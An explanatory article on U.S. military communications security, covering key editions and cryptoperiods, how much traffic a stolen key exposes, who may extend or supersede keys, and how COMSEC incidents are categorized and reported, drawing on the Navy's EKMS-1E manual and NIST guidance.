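# COMSEC incident reporting, emergency key supersession and cryptoperiod limits

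## Keys on classified networks and who controls them

Communications security (COMSEC) is the protection of government communications by encryption, together with control of the keys and equipment used for it. Armed forces and diplomats send classified messages over radio, satellites and leased cables that outsiders can tap, so they rely on encryption to keep the messages unreadable. Encryption depends on keys, which are secret values that people lose, copy and sometimes sell. Governments limit the damage by giving each key a fixed time in use (its cryptoperiod), requiring anyone who suspects a loss to report it, and letting a designated command withdraw a key ahead of schedule (emergency supersession).

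The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), also called EKMS-1E, is probably the most detailed public account of the U.S. rules. It binds the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's supply ships. The officer who signed it warned that departing from its procedures could lead to prosecution under the espionage laws.

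### Why the secret sits in the key

Encryption combines a message with a key to produce ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the key. The U.S. Navy therefore treats an encrypted signal as unclassified. Classified plain text is called "red" and encrypted traffic is called "black", and black traffic can share a trunk line or satellite channel with other users' traffic. The Navy also allows encrypted keys, under certain conditions, to cross NIPRNet, the Defense Department's unclassified network.

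Designers of encryption systems for classified networks assume that an enemy knows the algorithm and may own a copy of the machine. Navy practice partly reflects this assumption. Much of the Navy's encryption equipment is categorized as controlled cryptographic items, which are unclassified, though the Navy still tracks every piece. Loading a key changes the protection the equipment needs. For example, once a user enters the code that turns on secure mode in the Navy's security module for Iridium satellite phones, the module needs the same level of protection as the key inside it.

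A modern 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so nobody will find it by guessing, but a clerk with access to it can photograph it in a second. A stolen key can expose past messages as well as future ones, because an adversary who recorded last month's ciphertext can read all of it after buying last month's key.

### One net, one month

In a hypothetical example, a headquarters ashore and four ships share one encrypted radio circuit. Stations that share a key form a cryptonet, though the Navy's glossary reserves the word for three or more stations. The key that encrypts the five stations' messages is called a traffic key. All five must load the same traffic key at the same moment, or the station with the wrong key drops off the circuit.

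The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes most of the government's keys, supplies them in batches called editions. Each key in an edition is a segment. In its older physical form, an edition is a punched tape in a plastic canister, and the operator pulls out one segment at a time. A two-letter code printed on the canister shows what it holds. AA means 31 different keys, with one copy of each key and a new key used each day. The five stations in the example each receive a canister with the same contents, so there are 155 segments in total but only 31 different keys. On 14 June every station loads segment 14. The edition expires on 1 July, with segment 31 unused because June has 30 days.

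The cryptoperiod of each segment is a day, while the effective period of the edition is a month. The U.S. Navy's chapter on supersession also uses "effective period" for segments, but its annex for controlling authorities reserves the term for editions. The distinction between the two periods matters because an emergency order may replace a whole edition when a thief has seen only part of it.

Clerks track each item by its short title (a code for the series of key), its edition and the serial number of the individual copy. In the Navy's example, USKAT D 2333 is the short title, BC the edition and 18 the copy. Each edition is classed as reserve, effective or superseded. Stations keep reserve editions so that they can carry on when deliveries fail and switch if the current edition leaks.

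Reserve key also increases the amount a thief can steal. Suppose each ship keeps the July and August editions in its safe. A burglar who opens one safe on the morning of 14 June finds key for the rest of June, July and August, 79 days in all. Because all five stations use the same segments, he can read the whole net's traffic for those days, not only the robbed ship's. If the crew did not destroy segments 1 to 13, he can also decrypt any of the net's traffic his colleagues have recorded since the start of June.

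### Keys that carry other keys

Couriers are slow and may take weeks to reach a ship at sea. Headquarters can instead send the ship a new traffic key by radio, encrypted under a key-encryption key that the ship already holds. This is called over-the-air rekeying. Key-encryption keys also protect stored keys, such as those in the database on the computer a command uses to manage its keys.

Anyone who records the rekeying messages and later obtains the key-encryption key can decrypt every traffic key sent under it, and then every message sent under those traffic keys. This is why the U.S. Navy treats sending a traffic key under a key-encryption key of lower classification as a reportable incident. People will have guarded the key-encryption key less carefully than the traffic key it protects. The only exception is for emergencies in which the alternative would be communicating without encryption.

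### Traditional and modern key

Everything so far concerns what the Navy calls traditional key, where every member of the net receives the same secret in advance. With modern key, each device has its own key, and two devices use public-key cryptography to agree on a fresh traffic key, called the session key, each time they connect. In FIREFLY, NSA's protocol for this, the devices exchange non-secret credentials, from which each works out the same session key.

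A theft from one station exposes less traffic with pairwise modern key than with traditional key. Five stations make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. If they use pairwise modern key and a thief extracts the key from one ship, he threatens the four pairs that include that ship, and the other six remain safe. If they share a traditional key, he can read the traffic of all ten. Radio nets still have good reason to keep the older traditional key, because headquarters can broadcast one message to four ships under a shared key but would have to encrypt it four times under pairwise keys. Stations can also use FIREFLY to set up a key for a whole group, and the U.S. Navy classes that key as traditional.

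Traditional key arrives on a schedule, in editions with effective and supersession dates, whereas modern key has to be ordered and carries an expiry date instead. Every modern key has an identifying number, and loading the same key into two devices is itself an incident. After a loss, NSA can add the key's number to a compromised key list, which it distributes so that other equipment will reject the key. A key on paper tape shared by five stations can't be blocked this way, so after a loss all five must switch to another key.

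Public-key agreement can also provide forward secrecy, which means that stealing a long-term key does not reveal traffic recorded earlier. The textbook method is Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which starts from a large prime number p and a base g, both public. For each connection, headquarters picks a random secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The ship picks its own secret b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^(ab) mod p, from which they derive the session key. An eavesdropper sees both transmitted values but cannot feasibly work out a or b from them. Each side uses its long-term key only to sign the exchange, so that the other knows whom it is talking to. Afterwards the devices erase a, b and the session key. Someone who steals the ship's long-term key a month later can impersonate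 the ship but cannot decrypt the recorded traffic.

Some public-key schemes lack this property. If one device picks a session key and encrypts it under the other's long-term public key, anyone who later steals the matching private key can decrypt every recorded session. The Navy's public description of FIREFLY doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it has this weakness.

Traditional key provides part of the same benefit by cruder means. If all five crews promptly destroy used segments, the burglar finds no old key. Some equipment can also update a key through an irreversible calculation, so a burglar who steals today's key cannot work out yesterday's, but can run the calculation forward to get tomorrow's.

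### Who decides what

NSA has the most authority over keys on classified networks. It writes national COMSEC policy, develops the encryption equipment and produces most of the key, from facilities at Fort Meade and Finksburg in Maryland. The Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security rules for classified government networks, requires that keys for these networks come from NSA or a source it has approved. NSA also runs the national database of COMSEC incidents and judges those that involve misused cryptography or suspect people.

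Each military service has its own monitoring office. The Navy's is the Naval Communications Security Material System (NCMS). It keeps the central record of who holds which items, and tracks the most tightly controlled ones by serial number from production to destruction. It also writes the service's manuals, audits the commands that hold key, enters the service's incidents into NSA's database, and reports trends to NSA at least once a year. NCMS has an oversight role and does not run radio circuits, except where it manages a key itself.

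Each cryptonet has a controlling authority, the command responsible for it, such as a headquarters ashore. The controlling authority decides which stations belong to the net and how many copies of the key distributors should send, and it sets the time when all stations change key segments. It also publishes the dates when each edition takes effect and expires. Once a year it must check that the net still needs its key and has enough in reserve for unexpected needs. When a canister goes missing, the controlling authority normally judges whether the key is compromised, and it can order an emergency supersession. The U.S. Navy requires new controlling authorities to complete an NSA training course within 60 days.

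Modern key has no controlling authority. A command authority does similar work, mainly by appointing the people who may order key. It also sends NSA the identifying numbers to add to the compromised key list.

On a ship, the commanding officer appoints a COMSEC account manager in writing. The manager must be a serving member of the military or a civil servant, and takes a fifteen-day course before handling the account. The manager receives and stores the key, issues it to the people who need it and accounts for every item, but cannot decide when a key lapses. NCMS sends out a monthly status list, which the Navy describes as a guide and not as authority to destroy anything, because an emergency order may have made it out of date.

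The users are the radio operators and technicians who load the segments. They receive electronic key only through an account, never directly from NSA. For the more sensitive material the Navy requires two-person integrity, which means at least two authorised people must keep the key and each other in constant view whenever anyone handles it. Users are the people most likely to notice that a segment is missing, and everyone above them in the chain depends on them to report it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors, tells newly cleared staff in its *COMSEC Access Briefing 2021* (2021) that if someone reports a compromise, the government can replace the key and reduce the damage.

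### What is public, and how current it is

EKMS-1E is a service manual, and its chapter on incidents is based on a separate national rule, now called CNSSI 4003. The U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* (1995) cites the rule as NTISSI 4003, "Reporting and Evaluating COMSEC Incidents", and the Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000) cites the same title as NSTISSI 4003. The prefix changed with the name of the committee that issues the rule.

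The government does not appear to have published the national rules on COMSEC incidents. DCSA tells contractors that they may not release even unclassified COMSEC information without specific approval, so this is unsurprising. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021) is public, but it sets policy and assigns responsibilities across the department. Outsiders therefore know the national incident rules mainly from the documents the services wrote to apply them, and cannot always tell which details in the Navy's manual are the Navy's own additions. The latest public edition of that manual seems to be from June 2017, and it replaced one from April 2010.

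NSA has been replacing the EKMS computer system, which is built around a workstation and a key processor at each account, with the Key Management Infrastructure (KMI). The U.S. Army began its transition in fiscal 2012. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes KMI as a system in which central nodes at NSA sites serve client machines around the world. NSA authorised full deployment of the second version in November 2019, after tests in which DOT&E found the software effective and secure. Work on a third version started in July 2021, according to DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI)*, and slipped by six months the following spring because of hardware supply and configuration problems. In a later report, DOT&E was still urging the programme to stop crowding deliveries and tests together.

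The U.S. Navy's *EKMS for COs Handbook*, a short guide for commanding officers, refers Navy accounts that had already moved to KMI to a separate supplement, so some procedures in EKMS-1E, especially those tied to the old workstation, are probably out of date. The division of labour seems more likely to have lasted. EKMS-1E already covers controlling authorities who work in KMI and prescribes the same NSA course for them. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Communications Security Material System (NCMS)* page still lists compromise recovery and the central record for accounts on both systems among the monitoring office's duties.

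## How long a key may stay in use

Keys on a classified network expire on a schedule, even if no one suspects a theft. NSA sets the schedule for each series of keys, weighing security against operational need and how quickly it can produce and deliver replacements, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Controlling Authorities for COMSEC Keying Material* (1994). Controlling authorities may depart from that schedule only in an emergency. Key lifetimes range from a few hours to an indefinite period.

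### Why keys expire

The oldest reason to limit how long a key stays in use is codebreaking. Analysts attacking mid-twentieth-century cipher machines usually needed a lot of traffic in one key to find patterns, so changing keys daily limited how much they had to work with. This matters less with modern ciphers. *History COMSEC II*, a partly declassified volume of NSA lectures from 1981, reported that heavy traffic under one key had not been a dominant factor for many years in deciding how many stations could share it. The amount of traffic still limits key life on very fast links, where a packet counter can run out before the key is due to expire.

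The lecturer worried more about people. Each extra copy of a key, each extra person who handles it, and each extra day it exists adds a chance that someone will lose or sell it. NSA had a model that let planners balance the number of copies and handlers against the key's lifetime, so that a large net changed keys more often than a small one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of losing a key without noticing. If a net of 400 holders changes key once a month, each key builds up 12,000 holder-days and has about an 11 percent chance of leaking. If the net changes key daily, each key builds up only 400 holder-days and has a 0.4 percent chance of leaking, but the net uses 30 keys a month, so the chance that at least one of them leaks is still about 11 percent. With daily changes, a leak is about as likely in any month, but it exposes a day of traffic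 instead of a month.

Nobody knows the real probabilities of compromise. According to the U.S. Department of Defense lectures, NSA never had hard statistics, and trying to quantify the honesty of staff and the security of more than 3,000 accounts "drives us nuts". NSA generally felt comfortable with 250 to 400 holders of one key, though it tolerated a few nets with more than 2,000. The largest, with 5,945 copies of its key, served the KI-1A, a device that identifies aircraft as friendly. NSA did not care who learned a KI-1A key a minute after it expired, because an enemy could use the key to pose as a friend only while it was in effect.

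### What one stolen key gives away

Expiry also protects a net whose members never notice the theft. How much it protects them depends on four quantities, all measured here in days:

- T, the key's cryptoperiod
- a, the age of the key when the thief copies it
- D, the delay before someone discovers the theft
- R, the time it then takes to get a new key into every station

Assume that the adversary has recorded the net's traffic from the day the key came into use, and that the system has no forward secrecy. The stolen key opens the a days of traffic already on tape. It goes on opening new traffic for the D days until discovery and the R days until replacement. If the key expires before then, it opens nothing after day T. The total exposure in days of traffic is therefore

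min(T, a + D + R)

If a thief copies a monthly key (T = 30) on its tenth day (a = 10), the crew notices three days later (D = 3), and the net changes key two days after that (R = 2), the thief reads a + D + R = 15 days of traffic. With a daily key, he reads at most one day of traffic, whenever in the day he copies it, and the key expires before anyone notices the theft.

The response time D + R does not change the exposure from a stolen daily key, and it changes the exposure from a monthly key less than might be expected. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the key's life, and the response time L = D + R is no longer than T, the average exposure is T/2 + L − L²/2T. The T/2 term is traffic recorded before the theft, which no response can protect.

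| Cryptoperiod | Days exposed if nobody notices | Average days exposed if the net replaces the key 5 days after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1 |
| 7 days | 7 | 6.7 |
| 30 days | 30 | 19.6 |
| 90 days | 90 | 49.9 |

If the net with the monthly key replaced the key after one day instead of five, its average exposure would fall from 19.6 days to 16. If it still took five days but moved to weekly keys, the average would fall to 6.7 days.

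These figures assume a single theft. A short cryptoperiod does little against a clerk who copies each new key as it arrives, because the adversary regains access after every key change. The U.S. Department of Defense lectures mention an employee in the cryptographic centre of TRW, a defence contractor, who reportedly sold keys and photographs of a machine's circuits in at least a dozen separate transactions.

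### What a key change costs

Nets don't change key every hour, even if that would be safer, because each change takes work. In Vietnam, U.S. forces encrypted voice radio with NESTOR, a family of devices with separate versions for vehicles and ships, for aircraft, and for soldiers to carry on their backs. NSA's doctrine called for a new key every 24 hours. To load it, an operator set the pins on a mechanical loader to match a printed list and pushed the loader into the device. NSA's online museum exhibit *NESTOR (KY-38)* (2021) describes a shock sensor in the aircraft version that reset the keys to zero in a crash, so that the enemy could not recover the daily key from the wreck.

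At first every NESTOR station changed key at midnight, which put the secure radios out of service for several minutes. Lieutenant General Charles Myer, in the Army history *Division-Level Communications, 1962–1973* (1982), called midnight "tactically the worst possible time", because most contacts with the enemy came between 2200 and 0200. Some units also shared one loader, so soldiers had to move around in the dark to pass it on. Myer counted this among the reasons troops left the equipment unused. Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, also lists the midnight change among NESTOR's problems. The key change later moved to 0600.

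It is hard to tell how much the key change contributed to NESTOR's severe failure. The best estimates in 1970 suggested that troops were using only about one in ten of the more than 30,000 devices in the inventory. The U.S. Department of Defense lectures reproduce results from a questionnaire given to about 800 people who had some experience of the equipment in Southeast Asia. Of 540 answers to a question about its operational disadvantages, 223 were the inability to reach every desired station in cipher, and 115 were interruptions when the two ends fell out of step. The key change was not among the eight disadvantages listed, so the survey doesn't show how much it mattered.

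Rules about keys probably contributed to the most common complaint. Because the enemy could easily capture keys in Vietnam, NSA at first let only about 250 holders share a key, and later 400. South Vietnam therefore had many separate NESTOR nets, and users on different nets could not talk to each other. NSA eventually tolerated a single country-wide net for aircraft, because they might turn up anywhere. But keys were only part of the trouble, since some units had AM radios and others FM, and the Air Force took years to fit its aircraft with NESTOR.

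The U.S. Air Force instructs controlling authorities to choose the key-change time that least disrupts operations and to use the same time across the whole net.

### Reading the canister

In the two-letter code on a canister of key tape, the first letter stands for the number of different keys and the number of copies of each, and the second for the cryptoperiod. On U.S.-made key, A means daily, B weekly, C monthly, F three months, I six months and G a year. Special cases include D for a single special mission of no more than 24 hours, J for a month that starts on the day of first use, and E for no prescribed cryptoperiod. British-made key follows almost the same list, but J means "bi-monthly", so an operator with canisters from both countries has to check who made them.

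The table gives four examples. The U.S. Navy uses AA and ZB to illustrate its rules, and the other two combine letters from the same lists.

| Code | Different keys | Copies of each | Each key lasts | Keys in the canister cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 31 | 1 | 1 day | 31 days |
| ZB | 15 | 5 | 1 week | 15 weeks |
| TC | 12 | 1 | 1 month | 12 months |
| CF | 1 | 5 | 3 months | 3 months |

The fourth column is the cryptoperiod. The controlling authority's calendar sets the edition's effective period, which is usually a little shorter than the keys in the canister could cover. An edition coded ZB lasts a quarter (13 weeks) and leaves two keys unused. Ten-day material expires on the 11th, 21st and 31st. Some items, such as one-time pads, have no set date and expire once used.

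Keys that protect other keys often stay in use longer. The key that encrypts the database on a Navy account's workstation lasts three months, and the manager must replace it within 92 days. The FIREFLY key that the workstation needs to receive electronic keys from NSA's central facility must be renewed at least once a year. The U.S. Department of Defense lectures give a month as the usual life of the rekeying key in VINSON, the voice encryption system that replaced NESTOR.

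Anyone who steals a rekeying key can decrypt every traffic key sent under it. So if headquarters sends a new traffic key every day under a rekeying key that lasts a month, T in the formula must be a month, not a day.

### Running a key past its time

The U.S. Navy allows a key to stay in use past its scheduled change, for example if the new key hasn't arrived or a ship is halfway through a message. Each higher level of authority can approve a longer extension.

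| Who may approve it | When | Longest extension |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer | A transmission is in progress at key-change time | 2 hours |
| Controlling authority | Off-line systems, such as call signs, operational codes and authenticators | 72 hours |
| Controlling authority | Machine systems, such as the KG-84 data encryptor and the KY-57 voice encryptor | 7 days |
| Controlling authority | Tactical environment | 30 days |
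| NSA | Any other extension | NSA decides |

The crew does not have to tell the controlling authority about a two-hour extension. The operating doctrine for a particular machine can forbid the controlling authority from granting any extensions. NSA can approve an extension by telephone, but the controlling authority must then record who approved it, when, for which edition and segment, and when the extension ends. Running a key past its cryptoperiod without authority is a COMSEC incident, which the command must report.

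The U.S. Air Force had the same limits of two hours, 72 hours and a week in 1994, but no 30-day allowance for tactical units. It specified that the extension is added to the normal period, so a daily key on a machine system could run for eight days. When resupply was in doubt, it told controlling authorities to order the longest extension for every remaining key. A station with ten daily keys left could then operate for 80 days instead of ten, but a thief who stole one of those keys could read up to eight days of traffic instead of one.

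Controlling authorities who extend a cryptoperiod for reasons other than supply, such as a battle or field training, are encouraged to assess the risk first. The U.S. Navy and Air Force list the same considerations in almost the same words, probably because both took them from a national instruction, NTISSI 4006, which the Air Force document says it implements.

The size of the net is the first factor on the list, because a key held in many places is easier to steal and usually protects more traffic. Location also matters, since stations in the United States face less risk than those in unstable countries. Mobile units are more likely than fixed ones to lose key without noticing. The controlling authority should also consider how secret the traffic is and how long it stays valuable. An enemy does more damage by reading a strategic headquarters' messages than by learning where a platoon was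 yesterday.

Another consideration is whether the net could replace its key quickly. The controlling authority must have a plan for this and know roughly how long it would take in the worst case. The U.S. Navy recommends testing the plan, because an unscheduled change on a large net is extremely difficult to carry out without causing more confusion. In the formula, the plan determines R and extending the cryptoperiod raises T, so a controlling authority who extends without a plan loses both limits on the damage.

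The last consideration is whether the extension serves an operational need or only the operators' convenience. Both services noted that changes in procedure had confused people in combat. If an extension is unavoidable in battle, the net should start the planned cryptoperiod with a fresh key and change key at the first lull.

The 30-day allowance seems inconsistent with this list because it gives the longest extension to tactical users, who are the most likely to lose a key without knowing. In its favor, tactical traffic often loses its value quickly, and units in the field are the hardest to resupply. Their alternative to an old key may be no encryption at all, as it was for many pilots in Vietnam. Still, the allowance suspends the daily key change while it lasts, and a daily key used for 30 extra days gives a thief about as much traffic as a monthly key would.

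### How civilian guidance compares

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the equivalent guidance for civilian federal agencies. Many companies follow it voluntarily, but it does not bind classified networks. In the fifth revision, from 2020, Elaine Barker gives much the same reasons for limiting a key's life as the 1981 lectures do, and adds that a limit gives attackers less time to break into whatever protects the key. She also notes that when the cipher is strong, physical and procedural protection usually matters more than the algorithm in choosing a cryptoperiod.

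NIST divides a symmetric key's cryptoperiod into an originator-usage period, when the key may be used to encrypt, and a recipient-usage period, when it may be used to decrypt. The recipient-usage period can end later because an agency may need to read a file years after encrypting it. A ship's radio operator has no such need and destroys the key segment. The table gives the main figures from the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-57 Part 1.

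| Type of key | Suggested period of use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data-encryption key on a busy link | About a day to a week | Traffic builds up quickly under one key |
| Data-encryption key for small volumes | Up to 2 years to encrypt, then up to 3 more to decrypt | Less data at stake, but old data must stay readable |
| Key-wrapping key (a key-encryption key) | Up to 2 years, or about a day to a week if it protects many keys | One theft exposes every key under it |
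| Master key, from which a system derives others | About 1 year | One theft exposes every key derived from it |
| Private signature key | 1 to 3 years | A thief could forge signatures |
| Private authentication key | 1 to 2 years | A thief could impersonate its owner |
| Long-term key-agreement key | 1 to 2 years | A thief could recover shared secrets made with it |
| Ephemeral key-agreement key | One exchange | The devices have no reason to keep it |

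NIST and the Navy allow nearly the same period for a key on a busy link. Elsewhere NIST allows much longer periods, probably in part because of who holds the key. A company can keep a data-encryption key inside a hardware module that a handful of people administer, while a Navy traffic key may sit on paper tape aboard dozens of ships. NIST also warns in its fifth revision that changing hand-distributed keys more often can increase the risk of exposure, and that fewer, better-controlled deliveries may be safer. The Navy's daily tapes avoid part of this problem because the courier delivers a month of keys at once.

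A two-year key still leaves a large exposure if it encrypts traffic directly. If a thief steals it on day 600 and the response takes five days, the thief can read 605 days of recorded traffic. Civilian systems avoid this mostly by using ephemeral keys, which give them forward secrecy. A thief who gets the long-term key can then only impersonate a server, and only until someone withdraws the key. That remaining risk is one argument for the much shorter lifetimes that web certificates are moving to.

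NIST published a draft of the sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) in December 2025 and took comments on it until 5 February 2026. The draft still recommends cryptoperiods by key type. It adds the quantum-resistant algorithms that NIST has standardised, and it now treats keys that set up other keys separately from keys that protect stored keys. It leaves the time frames for each algorithm's approval to another NIST document, SP 800-131A. This separation is useful because an algorithm can lose its approval while its keys still have years left in their cryptoperiods.

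### Losing the whole edition

The one-day limit on a stolen daily key applies only if the thief gets a single segment, and a ship's safe usually contains far more.

Suppose a burglar takes a canister of daily keys on the evening of 10 June, when the crew has used ten segments. As before, the crew notices after three days and the net changes to a new edition two days later. If the crew destroyed the ten used segments, the burglar can read five days of traffic, from 11 to 15 June. If the used segments were still in the safe, he can also read the first ten days of the month, 15 days in all, the same as with a monthly key. If nobody notices the theft, he can read the traffic for the remaining 20 days of June.

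Segment length barely affects any of these figures. If the canister had held hourly keys, the burglar would still have got five days, because the response time and the amount of key in the safe limit him. The earlier holder-day estimate also understated the exposure of daily keys. On a ship that keeps reserve editions, the segment for 31 August may spend more than two months in the safe before use, and a thief can copy it on any of those days.

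Headquarters could issue fewer segments at a time, but the U.S. Air Force warns against removing segments from their packaging to hand them out separately, because the packaging protects the keys. It tells managers to issue whole editions unless operations prevent it. It does allow extracts for tactical units that need only a few keys, and in high-risk situations it wants the key in electronic form.

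NSA designed VINSON so that operators would not have to store key tape. In its plan for a small tactical net of 10 to 20 holders, each operator would load a rekeying key about once a month, and headquarters would send every later traffic key by radio. Operators would then have to guard only the machine. But according to the U.S. Department of Defense lectures, crews had spent decades learning to remove keys from unattended equipment, and they kept doing it. They erased their machines at night, kept tapes or loaded transfer devices, and reloaded the key in the morning. NSA had hoped to need only one transfer device for every ten or more machines. By 1981 users had ordered about 46,000 for the 140,000 machines NSA expected, or roughly one for every three. NSA also expected to supply tens of thousands of rolls of tape, each with a month of keys.

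## Reporting and judging a suspected compromise

A short cryptoperiod limits what a thief gains from an undetected key theft. Once a theft is discovered, the damage depends on how quickly a command that can replace the key learns of it. NSA set up the National COMSEC Incident Reporting System for reporting such incidents. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1E* explains the Navy's part of the system and includes a sample report from a fictional ship, USS *Shellback*. The report is a useful example because so little seems to have gone wrong.

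During a routine spot check on the *Shellback*, someone finds that one of the two sailors on radio watch has left the room, leaving the other alone with the key for about ten minutes. The key container is shut, but nobody has spun the dial to lock it. A full inventory shows nothing missing, and both sailors have TOP SECRET clearances, while the key is only SECRET. The ship must still report the incident to the controlling authority, with copies to NSA, the Navy's monitoring office (NCMS) and several headquarters.

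### What counts as an incident

A COMSEC incident is any occurrence that may endanger COMSEC material or the secure transmission of national security information, so a crew must report one before anyone knows whether it caused harm. The U.S. Navy divides incidents into three categories, and who judges an incident depends largely on its category.

| Category | Examples | Who normally judges it |
|---|---|---|
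| Cryptographic | Using an expired or superseded key; extending a cryptoperiod without authority; sending plain text because the equipment failed; skipping a machine's alarm test; a virus on the key-management workstation | NSA |
| Personnel | Defection; espionage; capture by an enemy; deliberate falsification of COMSEC records | NSA |
| Physical | A missing key segment; an unsecured container; one person alone with TOP SECRET key; a package with a damaged inner wrapper; unauthorised photographs of key; tampering | The controlling authority, or NSA for tampering, sabotage and special material such as GPS key |

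Cryptographic incidents often involve no theft. An operator who loads yesterday's key segment by mistake may encrypt two messages, m₁ and m₂, with the same stream k of key bits. Many cipher machines encrypt by adding the key stream to the message bit by bit without carrying, an operation written ⊕. An eavesdropper who adds the two ciphertexts gets (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂. The key cancels out, and analysts can often recover both messages from the result. Good machines prevent this by starting each message at a different point in the stream, but NSA still wants the mistake reported.

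In the physical category, if the crew cannot produce a required record that it destroyed or transferred an item, it must consider the item lost, even if everyone present remembers shredding it. Emergency destruction is also an incident, even when the crew acted correctly. A lost GPS receiver is an incident only if it held a key, although the Navy wants a report either way.

If a crew suspects tampering, it must wrap and seal the item, lock it in the most secure storage available and leave it unused until NSA sends instructions. If the crew suspects a hidden microphone or recorder, nobody may discuss it nearby or do anything that might alert whoever planted it.

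The services categorize some incidents differently. In both 1995 and 2000, the U.S. Air Force listed deliberate falsification of COMSEC records as a physical incident, which would normally go to the controlling authority. The Navy groups it with espionage and defection, so it goes to NSA. The Navy's choice seems better, because a false destruction record is the obvious way for a trusted clerk to hide a stolen key segment.

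### Practices dangerous to security

The U.S. Navy classifies lapses less serious than incidents as "practices dangerous to security." Commands do not report these to NSA. A single detail often determines whether a lapse is a practice or an incident.

| Practice dangerous to security | COMSEC incident |
|---|---|
| A package arrives with a damaged outer wrapper and an intact inner one | The inner wrapper is damaged |
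| Someone takes key out of its protective packaging too early but records it | Nobody recorded the removal |
| A device erases its keys for no clear reason | The device erases its keys and shows other signs of tampering |
| The crew destroys electronic key late | The crew destroys key tape late |

The Navy lists 23 practices that the account manager need only report in writing to the commanding officer. In the sample memorandum, for example, the manager reports that two accounting reports lack a second signature. Commands must report three other practices to NCMS: marking key as destroyed in the accounting system when it still exists, changing the preset password settings on the key-management workstation, and accidentally destroying key that the command then needs to replace. Both kinds of report are due within 72 hours of discovery.

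This sorting keeps trivial lapses from reaching NSA, but some significant ones also stay aboard, including failure to carry out the semi-annual self-assessment, the required spot checks or the inventory of the whole account. These checks would reveal a missing segment. A ship that skips them will discover fewer losses and report fewer incidents, and outsiders may not learn of the skipped checks until the next audit.

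The U.S. Air Force noted in 1995 that practices dangerous to security no longer counted as incidents, so its totals before and after that change are not comparable. The services also define incidents differently. The Air Force considered it a lesser lapse to use a key segment early or out of sequence without the controlling authority's consent, as long as nobody used the segment again. The Navy treats the same act as a cryptographic incident.

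### How fast the first report must go

The time allowed for the first report starts at discovery, and its length depends mainly on when the key is in force. The Air Force rules of 1995 and 2000 used almost the same scheme with different time limits.

| What the incident involves | First report, U.S. Navy 2017 | First report, U.S. Air Force 1995 | First report, U.S. Air Force 2000 | Time to judge, both services |
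|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in force | 24 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Key due to take effect within 15 days | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Espionage, tampering or unauthorised copying | 24 hours | Immediate precedence, no figure | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Key due later, reserve key or superseded key | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Anything else | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 working days |

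The Navy's 24-hour limit also covers theft and anything involving nuclear command and control. After sending an urgent report, the ship must keep someone who knows the details available to answer questions. Initial reports are exempt from MINIMIZE, the order that cuts ordinary message traffic during an emergency.

Superseded key has a 48-hour limit even though it is no longer used, presumably because an enemy may have recorded the traffic it protected. The controlling authority cannot get those messages back, but it can order a review of their contents.

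Suppose a ship discovers at 0900 on Monday that a canister of daily key is missing. The ship has until 0900 on Tuesday to report the loss, and the controlling authority then has until 0900 on Wednesday to judge it. These two days are part of the response time R in the exposure formula, and the net may use two segments from the missing canister during them. Under the Air Force's 1995 limit, the report would have been due by 1300 on Monday and the judgment by 1300 on Tuesday, 20 hours sooner. The controlling authority's 24 hours start only when it has enough information to judge, so a vague first report lengthens the response. If only one segment of a daily key is lost, it may expire before the judgment is made.

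A crew needs some of the 24 hours allowed for reporting to search the room and check the records, but it risks searching for too long. In 2000 the U.S. Air Force told its people to send whatever facts they had and follow up with an amplifying report. U.S. Army Europe forbade custodians to send an incident to a higher headquarters for evaluation before reporting it to the required addressees, because a misrouted report delays the judgement and may harm the whole net.

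The U.S. Navy requires commands to meet the reporting deadline even while the ship or an outside agency is still investigating. If a normal message might tip off a suspect, the command must tell NSA or NCMS by some other secure means.

Reporting rules are looser in the field. Units on a time-sensitive deployment may send a short report covering who, what, where, when and how, provided nobody suspects espionage. In combat, a unit that loses key must immediately tell the controlling authority by the fastest means it has. But if the key was due for supersession within 48 hours and nobody suspects espionage, the unit need not file an incident report. The Air Force's version, which applied to losses during hostilities, required the unit to later send a summary of everything it had lost, with dates and places. The Navy's article on the subject has no such requirement, so these losses may not appear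 in the incident record.

### What the report contains

The U.S. Navy prescribes eleven numbered paragraphs. They give:

1. the account number
2. the material, including its short title, edition, copy number and controlling authority
3. the people involved
4. a chronological account of what happened
5. details specific to the type of incident
6. the steps taken to limit the damage and prevent a repeat
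7. whether anyone is investigating
8. any damage assessment
9. whether the accounts need correcting
10. someone to contact
11. the dates of the last audit and self-assessment

The fifth paragraph is the most useful for estimating whether an enemy has the key. A ship that loses a canister overboard must estimate the water depth, the sea state, where the canister would most likely wash ashore and the chance that an unfriendly country could salvage it. It must also say whether the crew saw the canister sink and whether foreign vessels were nearby. If a canister goes missing ashore, the command must describe the last sighting, the search and how the office disposes of its waste, since many lost segments are presumably thrown out with the rubbish.

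The *Shellback* sends its report at 1929 GMT on 30 September 2016. It identifies the material as copy 1 of edition F of USKAT 4389, a SECRET key controlled by U.S. Fleet Forces Command. The container was in a restricted area with a cipher lock, an access list and a visitors' log. Only the segment in force was outside its canister. The ship promises to train everyone in the section and says a local inquiry is under way.

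The last paragraph of the sample message dates the last audit to July 2013 and the last self-assessment to September 2013, though the Navy expects a self-assessment twice a year. Somebody probably updated the heading of an older sample and left the rest unchanged. In a real message, dates three years old would be the most worrying part of the report.

Incident reports are classified at least CONFIDENTIAL, except those involving nuclear material under two-person control, which are at least SECRET. An enemy could learn from a report which key thefts the Navy has discovered.

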